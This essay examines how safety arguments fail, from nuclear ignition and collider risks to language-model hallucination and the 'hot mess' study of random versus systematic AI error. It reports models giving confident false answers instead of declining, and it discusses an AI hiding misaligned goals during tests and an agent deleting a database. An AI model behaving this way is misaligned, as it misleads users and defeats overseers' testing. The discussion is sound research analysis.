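### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Physicists had already considered a far worse accident during the Second World War. A nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and the energy released might heat the surrounding air until the reaction spread around the world. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts that Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk this.

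Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument against ignition in a Los Alamos report of August 1946, a year after the first nuclear explosion. They compared two rates:

- **Energy gained.** Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other. The three physicists therefore assumed that nuclei would react practically whenever they came close enough to touch, and that each reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), a deliberately high figure.
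- **Energy lost.** Hot air contains free electrons, which give off radiation when they pass near nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes instead of keeping the air hot.

The reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it. The physicists found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was large in cooler air but shrank as the temperature rose, and just above 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees) it reached its minimum, with losses only about 1.6 times gains.

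No bomb could come close to producing that temperature in enough air. The heated region would have to be about 57 metres in radius, or the reaction products would carry their energy out of it. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy went into the air, and by the report's estimate at most 1% would. The first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a larger region, the radiation would pick up more energy from the hot electrons on its way out, so the air would cool even faster.

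The paper could not, however, rule out a more complicated way for the reaction to keep going. It also warned that a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might still contaminate the atmosphere disastrously. It called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental foundations. Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, supported the paper's conclusion in 1979. They calculated that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. Igniting even an ocean with 20 times as much deuterium as ours would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

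### What two calculations can tell us

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord observes that the physicists got the atmosphere calculation right but the Bravo calculation wrong. He warns that this doesn't mean ignition had a 50% chance, but he thinks the record was not reliable enough to stake humanity's future on.

The comparison is a useful warning, but we can't estimate an error rate from it. If one calculation in two fails, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 1% to 99%. Ord also didn't choose the cases at random. People remember Bravo because the prediction failed. Adding Mike, whose yield was close to its design figure, makes the record one failure in three, and adding Romeo as well makes it two in four, although both failures have the same cause.

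The two calculations also had different purposes. The Bravo designers wanted the most likely yield, so they could be wrong in either direction. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted to know whether ignition was possible at all, so they exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. A threefold underestimate of the energy gained, an error as large as Bravo's, would have erased their smallest calculated margin, which was a factor of 1.6. But they had already assumed an extreme reaction rate, and no bomb could have heated enough air anyway, so their argument, unlike the Bravo prediction, could survive a fairly large mistake.

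### Why the designers' ability was not enough

Ord and colleagues divide a scientific argument into a theory (the general science), a model that applies the theory to a particular case, and a calculation that works out the answer. In their view, Bravo's designers understood the theory but used too narrow a model. Because the model left out lithium-7, even a perfect calculation would have given the same wrong yield, and so would a second calculation done as a check.

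Mike could not have exposed the mistake, because it contained no lithium fuel. The Bravo designers were predicting how a new fuel would behave in conditions that no American test had produced. Physicists had already seen such a prediction fail, though harmlessly, in the laboratory. Egon Bretscher measured how readily deuterium and tritium fuse at Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) quotes an official history of 1947, which called the result "very much larger than had been anticipated".

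Bravo shows that very able people can miss an important premise even when they know that the stakes are high. Greater ability might still have helped, since a more able physicist might have asked what fast neutrons do to lithium-7, and a laboratory experiment could probably have answered the question before the test. We can't tell from Bravo how strongly ability is related to error, because no less able team was building the same bomb.

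Some errors are harder to discover in advance. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He could not have included the heat from radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered. Ord and colleagues call this a failure of theory. More careful reasoning from the physics of the day would not have corrected the estimate, although a better scientist might have been less confident in it.

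### Allowing for a flaw in the safety argument

Ord and colleagues use Bravo to make a general point about very small risks. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. The true risk must also include the chance that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

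P(X|A) is the risk if the argument is sound, which is the only part that the report has calculated. Suppose this is one in a billion, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is one in 10,000. Then:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.0001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0000001

This is about one in ten million, or a hundred times the calculated risk. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so if the catastrophe happened, there would be about a 99% chance that the argument had been flawed.

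The answer depends heavily on P(X|not A), which is usually the hardest number to estimate. The table keeps the other two numbers the same:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk | Compared with the calculated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million | 1,000 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 million | 100 times |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million | 2 times |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | the same |

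The first row is Ord and colleagues' example. The last two rows show that the danger can be small even when an argument is flawed, because its conclusion may be true for other reasons.

The correction matters only for very small calculated risks. If the calculated risk is 10%, the same small chance of a flaw hardly changes the total. A flaw could often just as easily make the true risk lower than calculated, but a calculated risk of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it can be too low by far more.

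Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of any way that dropping a pencil could do this, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two risks cancel out. This reply doesn't apply to a hydrogen bomb, which could cause harm in obvious ways.

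### How often scientific arguments fail

Ord and colleagues collect several figures to show that one in 1,000 is not too pessimistic for P(not A):

- Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large medical database. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.
- In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.
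- Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time when they give drugs, although they know that a mistake could kill someone.

These figures are a rough guide at best. A rounding error rarely changes a paper's conclusion, and neither medical papers nor drug doses are much like a physicist's safety argument. But journals retract only papers whose flaws somebody has noticed, so retraction counts miss many serious mistakes. Some errors stay hidden until conditions become extreme. For nine years, a standard search program in the Java programming language contained a bug that appeared only in searches of very large lists.

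The most relevant example is from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more strange matter. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in its argument. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

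The safety case relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth. This reasoning was flawed because only survivors can make that observation, the same problem as in the estimates of natural extinction risk. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005. They corrected for the problem and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the experts' conclusion seems to have been right despite the mistake.

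Physicists later raised similar questions about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. No argument is reliable enough to justify a number that small. Even if the chance of a flaw in the argument were one in a million, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a million, the combined chance would be 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times as large as 10⁻⁴⁰.

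Mangano's written analysis with Steven Giddings is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a single argument. They conclude that any black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, in which case natural collisions would already have produced black holes that the Earth could stop, and the Earth has survived. Even if they lost their charge, the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars would show that black holes grow too slowly to threaten the Earth.

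If two arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But two teams that both left out lithium-7, which made up 60% of the lithium in Bravo, would have agreed on the wrong yield. Ord and colleagues therefore also recommend a "red team" that tries to show that the danger is real. For Bravo, such a team might have started by asking what the lithium-7 would do.

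## False answers from more capable language models

A language model is a program that learns to write by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. Like an expert, it can say that it doesn't know the answer to a question. A model that never did so would state many falsehoods, however much it knew. Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a model a hallucination. If Bostrom is right, more capable models should hallucinate less. They have usually given more correct answers, but some have also given more false ones.

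### Larger models that declined less

An early result went against Bostrom. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested language models on 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception, on subjects such as health, law and politics. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues explain that the models were trained to imitate text from the web, so a larger model may be better at imitating the web's misconceptions. They expected changing the training objective to help more than increasing the model's size.

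Another problem appeared later, when developers trained models to follow instructions. In 2024 Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared older and newer models in the journal *Nature*. The older ones often avoided a question. The newer ones, which were larger and had more of this training, gave a sensible-looking wrong answer much more often, according to a short summary, *Scaled-up Instructable Model Become Less Reliable*. The AI researcher Andreas Kaltenbrunner pointed out in a comment for Science Media Centre Spain that the newer models still tended to do better on difficult tasks. In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert says that people rely on the models too much and fail to recognise wrong results.

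The same thing seemed to happen in 2025 on PersonQA, OpenAI's test of publicly available facts about people. In the results, which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduces, the new o3 model answered 59% of the questions correctly, compared with 47% for the older o1, but its hallucination rate was 33%, compared with 16%. If both figures are shares of all questions, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%, and o3 gave 12 more correct answers and 17 more false ones per 100 questions. A smaller new model, o4-mini, did worse than o1 on both measures. Willison doubted that the result deserved its many headlines and could find no further details of the test.

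### Counting right, wrong and declined answers

Suppose that two models each answer the same 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 60 |
| Wrong | 20 | 35 |
| Declined | 40 | 5 |
| Accuracy (right ÷ all questions) | 40% | 60% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong ÷ all questions not answered correctly) | 20 ÷ 60 = 33% | 35 ÷ 40 = 88% |
| Net score (right − wrong) | 20 | 25 |

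B gives more correct answers than A, but also more false ones. A test that reports only accuracy would rank B far ahead and leave out its 15 extra false answers. Even the net score slightly favours B, because each false answer cancels exactly one correct answer.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), who work at the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, use these three measures in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models cannot search the web, and they are told to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong. A separate model marks each answer as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted.

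The table gives results per 100 questions for seven models from late 2025 to September 2026. Figures that Artificial Analysis did not publish are calculated from those it did, so some rows don't add up to exactly 100.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | 40 | 6 | 88% |
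| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 23 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 20 | 35 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 resemble models A and B. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 led the company's general capability index by three points and recalled more facts on this benchmark than any other model, but also gave nearly twice as many false answers as Opus 4.7.

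Google's two models are better evidence that ability is only part of the cause, because one succeeded the other. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports the high hallucination rate of Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis, but gave just over half as many false answers, mainly because it stopped guessing at many questions it couldn't answer.

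The hallucination rate can also make a good model look bad. Claude Fable 5.1 gave about as many false answers as the much weaker Claude 4.5 Haiku and four times as many correct ones, but its hallucination rate was far higher because the rate covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. Those were 33 in 100 for Fable and 84 in 100 for Haiku. A model could get a perfect rate by declining every question. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that is very unlikely to have achieved it through knowledge.

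Jackson and colleagues concluded that a model's general capability does not reliably predict a low hallucination rate. The older Llama 3.1 405B had a higher net score than several newer models with higher capability scores. Still, the best models have improved a great deal. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero, which is what a model would score by declining every question, and the best scored 4.8. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 44.

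In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. On the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 again had the highest accuracy, with 68 right and about 22 wrong in every 100. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, with about 59 right and 5 wrong. Its sister model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a hallucination rate of 4%. A model can therefore know a lot and still decline to answer most of what it doesn't know, which no model on this benchmark had managed a year earlier.

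These figures overstate how often people get false answers in ordinary use. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that only an expert could answer, and users can usually let the model search the web. An AI system wrote the questions, and some of its reference answers may be wrong. Memorised answers seem to be a smaller problem, because 86 models scored almost the same on the published questions as on the secret ones.

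### Facts that a model cannot work out

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on the two main stages of training. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI when it appeared.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a pretrained model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate at the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. An extreme case illustrates the factor of two. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will still sort half of them correctly by chance, but almost every birthday it writes will be wrong.

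Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. They use a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which estimates how much remains unseen from the share of observations seen exactly once. For example, a naturalist who has seen many species only once on a trip has probably missed many others. Two members of the team, Kalai and Vempala, had derived a simpler form of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not allow for models that can decline to answer.

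The title refers to calibration, the match between how confident an agent is and how often it is right. If a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days, it rains on about 70 of them. Pretrained models are often well calibrated but still state falsehoods. A calibrated model that has never seen a person's birthday gives each date a probability of about 1 in 365. Any date it then writes is almost certainly wrong, and the reader can't see the low probability the model gave it.

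More ability removes some of these errors. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts, it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. But reasoning can't recover a birthday that was never in the training text. Kalai and colleagues add that the limits of computation would stop even a superhuman AI from deciphering a message if the code were strong enough. To avoid giving a false answer to such questions, an agent has to find the information elsewhere or admit that it doesn't know.

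Hallucination is not inevitable. A program that answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. But it would be very poor at predicting ordinary text, which is the skill that pretraining rewards.

### How scoring rewards a guess

In the second stage, post-training, developers try to make the model more useful and truthful. They judge progress largely by benchmarks, and Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular ones gave credit only for correct answers. On such a test, declining to answer earns the same score as a wrong answer, so a model does best on average by always guessing.

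Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is:

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

Answering beats declining when the expected score from answering is above zero, which happens when *p* is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*). The table shows this score for several levels of confidence. The model should decline wherever the score is negative.

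| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With no penalty, even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday is worth making. A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which is a slip.)

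Which model scores best also depends on the size of the penalty. Model B scores higher than model A with a penalty of 1 (25 to 20), but lower with a penalty of 3 (−45 to −20). On the revised AA-Omniscience results, a penalty of 9 would give Gemini 4 Carbon a score of about 17 and Claude Fable 5.1 about −130. This is somewhat unfair to Fable, since nobody told it that the penalty for a false answer would be so large.

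If an error is a failure by the agent's own standards, a wrong answer doesn't clearly count as one when training has rewarded guessing. A student who guesses in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers may get the question wrong, but guessing was still the right policy for getting marks. If a model guesses for a similar reason, it gives its users a falsehood that its makers did not want, while doing well at what training rewarded. That is closer to misalignment than to a simple mistake. On AA-Omniscience, though, the models were instructed to decline when unsure, so for a model that aims to follow instructions, guessing when unsure was a failure by its own standards.

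### A test of the proposed remedy

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty for wrong answers in the question itself, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident. They also want the main benchmarks to change. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that adding a few tests of uncertainty is not enough while the main scoreboards reward lucky guesses.

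*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the version published in *Nature*) tested this by giving 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one condition, each model just answered the question. In the other, it answered twice and judged whether its two answers agreed, then gave the first answer if they did and declined to answer if they didn't.

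When the questions didn't mention scoring, this check reduced false answers but also reduced accuracy, so a company that wanted the highest accuracy would have rejected it. The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question, using rules equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, and the version with the check scored higher for every model at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model used its second look to choose the better answer instead of declining.)

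The experiment supports part of their argument, since it suggests that better scoring would give companies a reason to adopt methods that reduce false answers. It doesn't show that a model trained under such scoring would become more truthful, because nobody retrained the four models. The check misses any falsehood that a model repeats in both answers, and it takes three runs of the model instead of one.

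A scoring rule alone may not stop models from answering too often. In the same experiment, all four models were told the rule, but with penalties of 3 and 9 they scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to decline every question. Either they were overconfident, or training had made guessing too strong a habit for one line of instructions to override. If they were overconfident, a penalty helps only if training also corrects their confidence. An agent that gives a falsehood a 99% chance of being true will state it even with a penalty of 9. KataGo was similarly overconfident when it rated its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before it lost.

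Training may be able to correct this. MIT News' *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* describes a method that rewards a model for good calibration during training. Its developers at MIT say it removes the overconfidence without reducing accuracy. That would test the remedy more directly than rescoring finished models, although the article is the university's account of its own work.

### Limits of the guessing explanation

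Kalai and colleagues probably overstate how much public scoreboards lead models to guess. All the large AI companies compete on much the same benchmarks, yet in spring 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 gave a wrong answer, rather than declining, on 36% of the questions it didn't get right, and GPT-5.5 did so on 86%. If accuracy tests forced every company to build models that guess, these rates should have been closer. Anthropic, which makes Claude, may have rewarded declining more, or it may have found a better way to teach Claude to decline. The gap between the two Gemini models also suggests that a developer can change this behaviour before the rest of the field changes its tests.

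Rankings may still have helped reduce false answers. By September 2026 Artificial Analysis had made AA-Omniscience one of the ten tests in its general index, so at least one prominent ranking now penalizes false answers. Net scores rose over the same period, but the models also learned more facts, and published scores don't show how much of the rise, if any, came from the ranking rather than from other changes in training.

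No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use, either. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a false weight limit for a lift, and that overstating the limit is worse than a small mistake in a student's notes. The same model would need to guess freely in a quiz but readily decline to answer in an engineering office. A test can deal with this by stating the penalty in each question, but most people who ask for the weight limit won't say how bad a mistake would be, so the model will have to work that out from the context.

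Web search helps with many missing facts. But when a search finds nothing and the scoring gives no credit for declining to answer, a guess still has the higher expected score.

These results show that a model's knowledge and its tendency to decline questions it can't answer can improve separately, though Bostrom expected them to improve together. A more capable model knows more, which by itself reduces the number of questions it can get wrong. Whether it recognises and declines the rest depends heavily on what its developers reward. The error rate can therefore rise even as ability improves, as it apparently did between o1 and o3, or fall by almost half with no gain in knowledge, as it did between the two Gemini models. A superintelligence would know far more than any of these models, but it would also face questions that nobody has answered, where a confident guess could do much more damage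 than a wrong answer about someone's birthday.

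## Random and systematic errors as language models grow

A language model that gets a birthday wrong may give the same wrong date every time (a systematic error) or a different date each time (a random error). Counting false answers does not distinguish between the two, although repeating the work catches mostly random errors. Some researchers expect more intelligent systems to make mostly random errors.

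### A survey about intelligence and coherence

The idea comes from *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a 2023 essay by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. He proposes that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Humans, for example, are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they change their goals, contradict themselves and sabotage their own plans. He doubts that a superintelligence would pursue one goal with great consistency, as the paperclip maker does, though many arguments about its danger assume this. Torres used the human record similarly, but to argue about mistakes rather than consistency.

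To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people he knew. All had a PhD or were working towards one, and most had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them each listed entries in one category: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, or institutions such as companies and governments. Five people, including the one who listed the organisms, then ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell them his hypothesis, shuffled the list for each of them, and asked nobody to rank by both qualities, so that their opinions about AI risk would be less likely to affect the answers.

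When people ranked an entry as more intelligent, others tended to rank it as less coherent. This held separately for living creatures, institutions and machine learning models. The raters also considered the models far less coherent than living creatures judged equally intelligent.

Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot experiment and describes most of its weaknesses himself. The group was small and its members had similar backgrounds. They largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question about coherence differently. Clever animals may also be harder to understand. A crow could be as consistent as a sea anemone but look less so because people understand less of what it does.

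The wording of the questions limits what we can learn from the survey about mistakes. Raters had to judge both how well an entity's behaviour fits a single fixed goal and how far it undermines itself. A woman who runs a business, plays the cello and raises three children has more goals than a sea anemone, but only undermining those goals might be an error. Raters also had to ignore, as far as they could, how effectively an entity uses its intelligence, and that effectiveness is roughly what Torres means by intelligence.

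Even if the rankings are right, a less coherent agent may achieve more. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. In invented units, an animal that applies 90% of an ability of 10 has an effective ability of 9, while a person who applies 30% of an ability of 1,000 has an effective ability of 300.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

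Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the raters' opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was on the team, which did the research in the summer of 2025 through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They gave language models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, so it measures systematic error. Variance is how widely the separate answers scatter around their average, so it measures random error. The model of human forecasters' errors, with its bias and noise, rests on a similar split. The team then calculated the random share of the total, which they call error-incoherence:

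error-incoherence = variance / error

This is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers are right on average but scattered.

Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A, and a model chooses A six times out of ten and B the other four. Its average answer is 60% A and 40% B, so its bias² is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32. Its answers have a variance of 0.48 around that average. The total error is therefore 0.80, and the error-incoherence is 60% because variance makes up 60% of that total. A model that chose B all ten times would have a total error of 2.00, all of it bias, and an error-incoherence of 0%.

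Because error-incoherence is a share, it can rise while both kinds of error fall. Here are two invented models:

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Large | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 60% |

The large model has a quarter of the small model's error. Its systematic error is 87% lower and its random error 40% lower, so most of the remaining error is random. Error-incoherence, the random share of the error, therefore rose from 25% to 60%, which on its own could wrongly suggest that the model had become less reliable.

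### Errors on longer tasks

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on several kinds of task:

- GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions at graduate level;
- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on a wide range of subjects;
- SWE-bench Verified, 500 real programming problems, each with automatic tests that check the model's code;
- questions about the model's own attitudes, for example to being switched off.

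The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question from each model. For GPQA and MMLU, they put ten different sets of sample questions before the real one and took three answers with each set, so the variance includes the effect of prompt changes that should make no difference. They also asked the commercial models for a probability for each option, which can show uncertainty even when the chosen answer stays the same. The method assumes that the answer key is right, since a wrong key would look like bias in the model.

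The clearest result is that, on every task, errors were more random where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. On the science questions, random and systematic error both rose with the length of the reasoning, but random error rose faster. In one extreme case, a question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

Models tend to reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain why longer reasoning comes with more random errors. The team therefore compared attempts at the same question that were longer than the median with those that were shorter. On GPQA the longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much more random. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget (a setting that controls how much they reason) improved accuracy, and it made errors slightly less random for every model except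 Sonnet 4. Extra reasoning time therefore doesn't seem to cause the randomness. A model may reason for unusually long because it is already confused, and more time to check its work may help a little.

A critic of the study suggests that the result comes from the questions rather than the models. A short argument can make only one or two of the options look right, but a long one can often make a case for nearly any of them. Longer attempts would then end in a wider range of answers whoever was reasoning. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. If the critic is right, we learn less from the result about how language models work, but long attempts would still be less predictable.

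Hägele and colleagues did not test why errors become more random with length. They point out that random deviations accumulate unless something corrects them, but this can't be the whole explanation, because systematic deviations also accumulate, and faster. Suppose a walker strays one metre left or right at random with every step and also drifts ten centimetres to the left. After 100 steps, the random deviations and the drift have each typically moved him about 10 metres off course. After 10,000 steps, the random deviations add up to about 100 metres and the drift to 1,000. If language models erred like this walker, their errors would become more systematic on long tasks. More likely, an early slip changes what the model does next, so two attempts that begin almost identically end up far apart.

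### Larger models on easy and hard questions

The results on size are less clear. The team compared Qwen3 models of different sizes and grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a rough measure of difficulty. The larger models were more accurate. Their errors were less random than the smaller models' on easy questions, but more random on the hardest ones. Systematic error fell with size at about the same rate in every group, while random error fell much more slowly on the hardest questions.

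Part of any rise in error-incoherence with model size may come from how error-incoherence is calculated. If a model's code passes a single automatic test in a share *p* of runs, the bias² is (1 − *p*)², the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and the total error is 1 − *p*. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, which here equals *p*. A model that improves from passing the test 10% of the time to passing it 90% of the time therefore goes from 10% to 90% error-incoherence, and further improvement will make it look more incoherent until it passes every time. This doesn't explain the result for length, because the models made more errors on longer programming problems, which on any single test would lower error-incoherence rather than raise it.

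RobertM, a forum writer, argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) that the evidence on size is mixed and leans against the paper's claim. In Google's Gemma3 models, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. RobertM thinks the small rises in Qwen3 are noise. Meta's Llama3 models showed no rise on the hardest MMLU questions. In the team's own analysis, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than size did.

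The random share of error rose most clearly with size in an artificial experiment. The team used an optimiser, a procedure that looks for the lowest point of a mathematical function by repeatedly stepping downhill. They recorded its steps on a simple function and trained neural networks to imitate them. The networks were tiny, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 32 billion in the largest Qwen3 model in the study. Each network then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. The larger networks followed the correct path for longer. Size reduced their systematic error much more than their random error, so a larger share of the remaining error was random.

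Hägele and colleagues conclude that larger models learn what to aim at faster than they learn to pursue it reliably. RobertM objects that the small networks missed the bottom because they lacked ability, not because they were competently aiming at something else. If so, the experiment has little to do with misalignment. A commenter who defended the study replied that it is still some evidence that models learn the right target first, though how strong that evidence is remains an open question.

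This experiment also used a different kind of randomness. The networks always took the step with the highest probability, so each would repeat the same path from the same starting point. The scatter came from the different starting points. An error that recurs whenever the task is repeated counts as systematic here, so the rise in "random" error may not mean that larger networks are less predictable.

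### Averaging several attempts

The team also tested averaging, the usual remedy for random error. They had o4-mini answer every GPQA question 320 times and averaged its probabilities in groups of up to 32 answers. As statistical theory predicts, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of answers in each group, and the bias did not change.

For the large model in the invented example, averaging would work like this:

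| Attempts combined | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.100 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.070 | 43% |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 20% |
| 32 | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.042 | 4% |

Combining 32 attempts removes 58% of the large model's error. The small model's error would fall by only 24%, from 0.40 to about 0.30, because its bias² is 0.30. High error-incoherence therefore helps when repeating a task takes little time or money, because people can remove most of the error without building a better model.

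Many tasks can't be repeated. An agent that has deleted a company's database can't average that attempt with nine others. An agent could draw up several plans and compare them before acting, which would catch some mistakes in planning but none in carrying out the plan. Hägele and colleagues accept that averaging is often impractical for agents whose actions are irreversible, and they expect other ways of correcting errors to reduce the random share of error too.

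### What random errors imply about goals

Hägele and colleagues were interested in error mainly because of misalignment. In their view, a model that competently pursues the wrong goal will fail the same way each time, so its errors will show up as bias. If the errors of capable models are mostly random, future failures may look more like industrial accidents. Their example, which would be an accident in Torres's sense, is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

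RobertM thinks the word "incoherence" makes this argument look better than it is. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is too muddled to carry out a plan, but the ratio can be high even for an agent that almost never fails. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Practically all of its error is random, but that is no reason to think it couldn't pursue a harmful goal. Meanwhile, a broken program that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent by this measure.

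Another commenter points out that variation can be deliberate. The best strategy in rock, paper, scissors is to choose at random, because an opponent can exploit a predictable player. Someone who treated all variation as noise would call a perfect player highly incoherent.

The commenter who defended the study thinks the ratio is still some evidence about an AI's goals. Suppose an AI is very good at achieving goals in general but has acquired the wrong one. In most situations it would know the best way to pursue that goal and do it every time, so its failures would be consistent. Random failures are therefore some evidence that the AI isn't like this. RobertM replies that an AI hiding its real goals would behave well during tests, and the few errors it made in them could easily be random.

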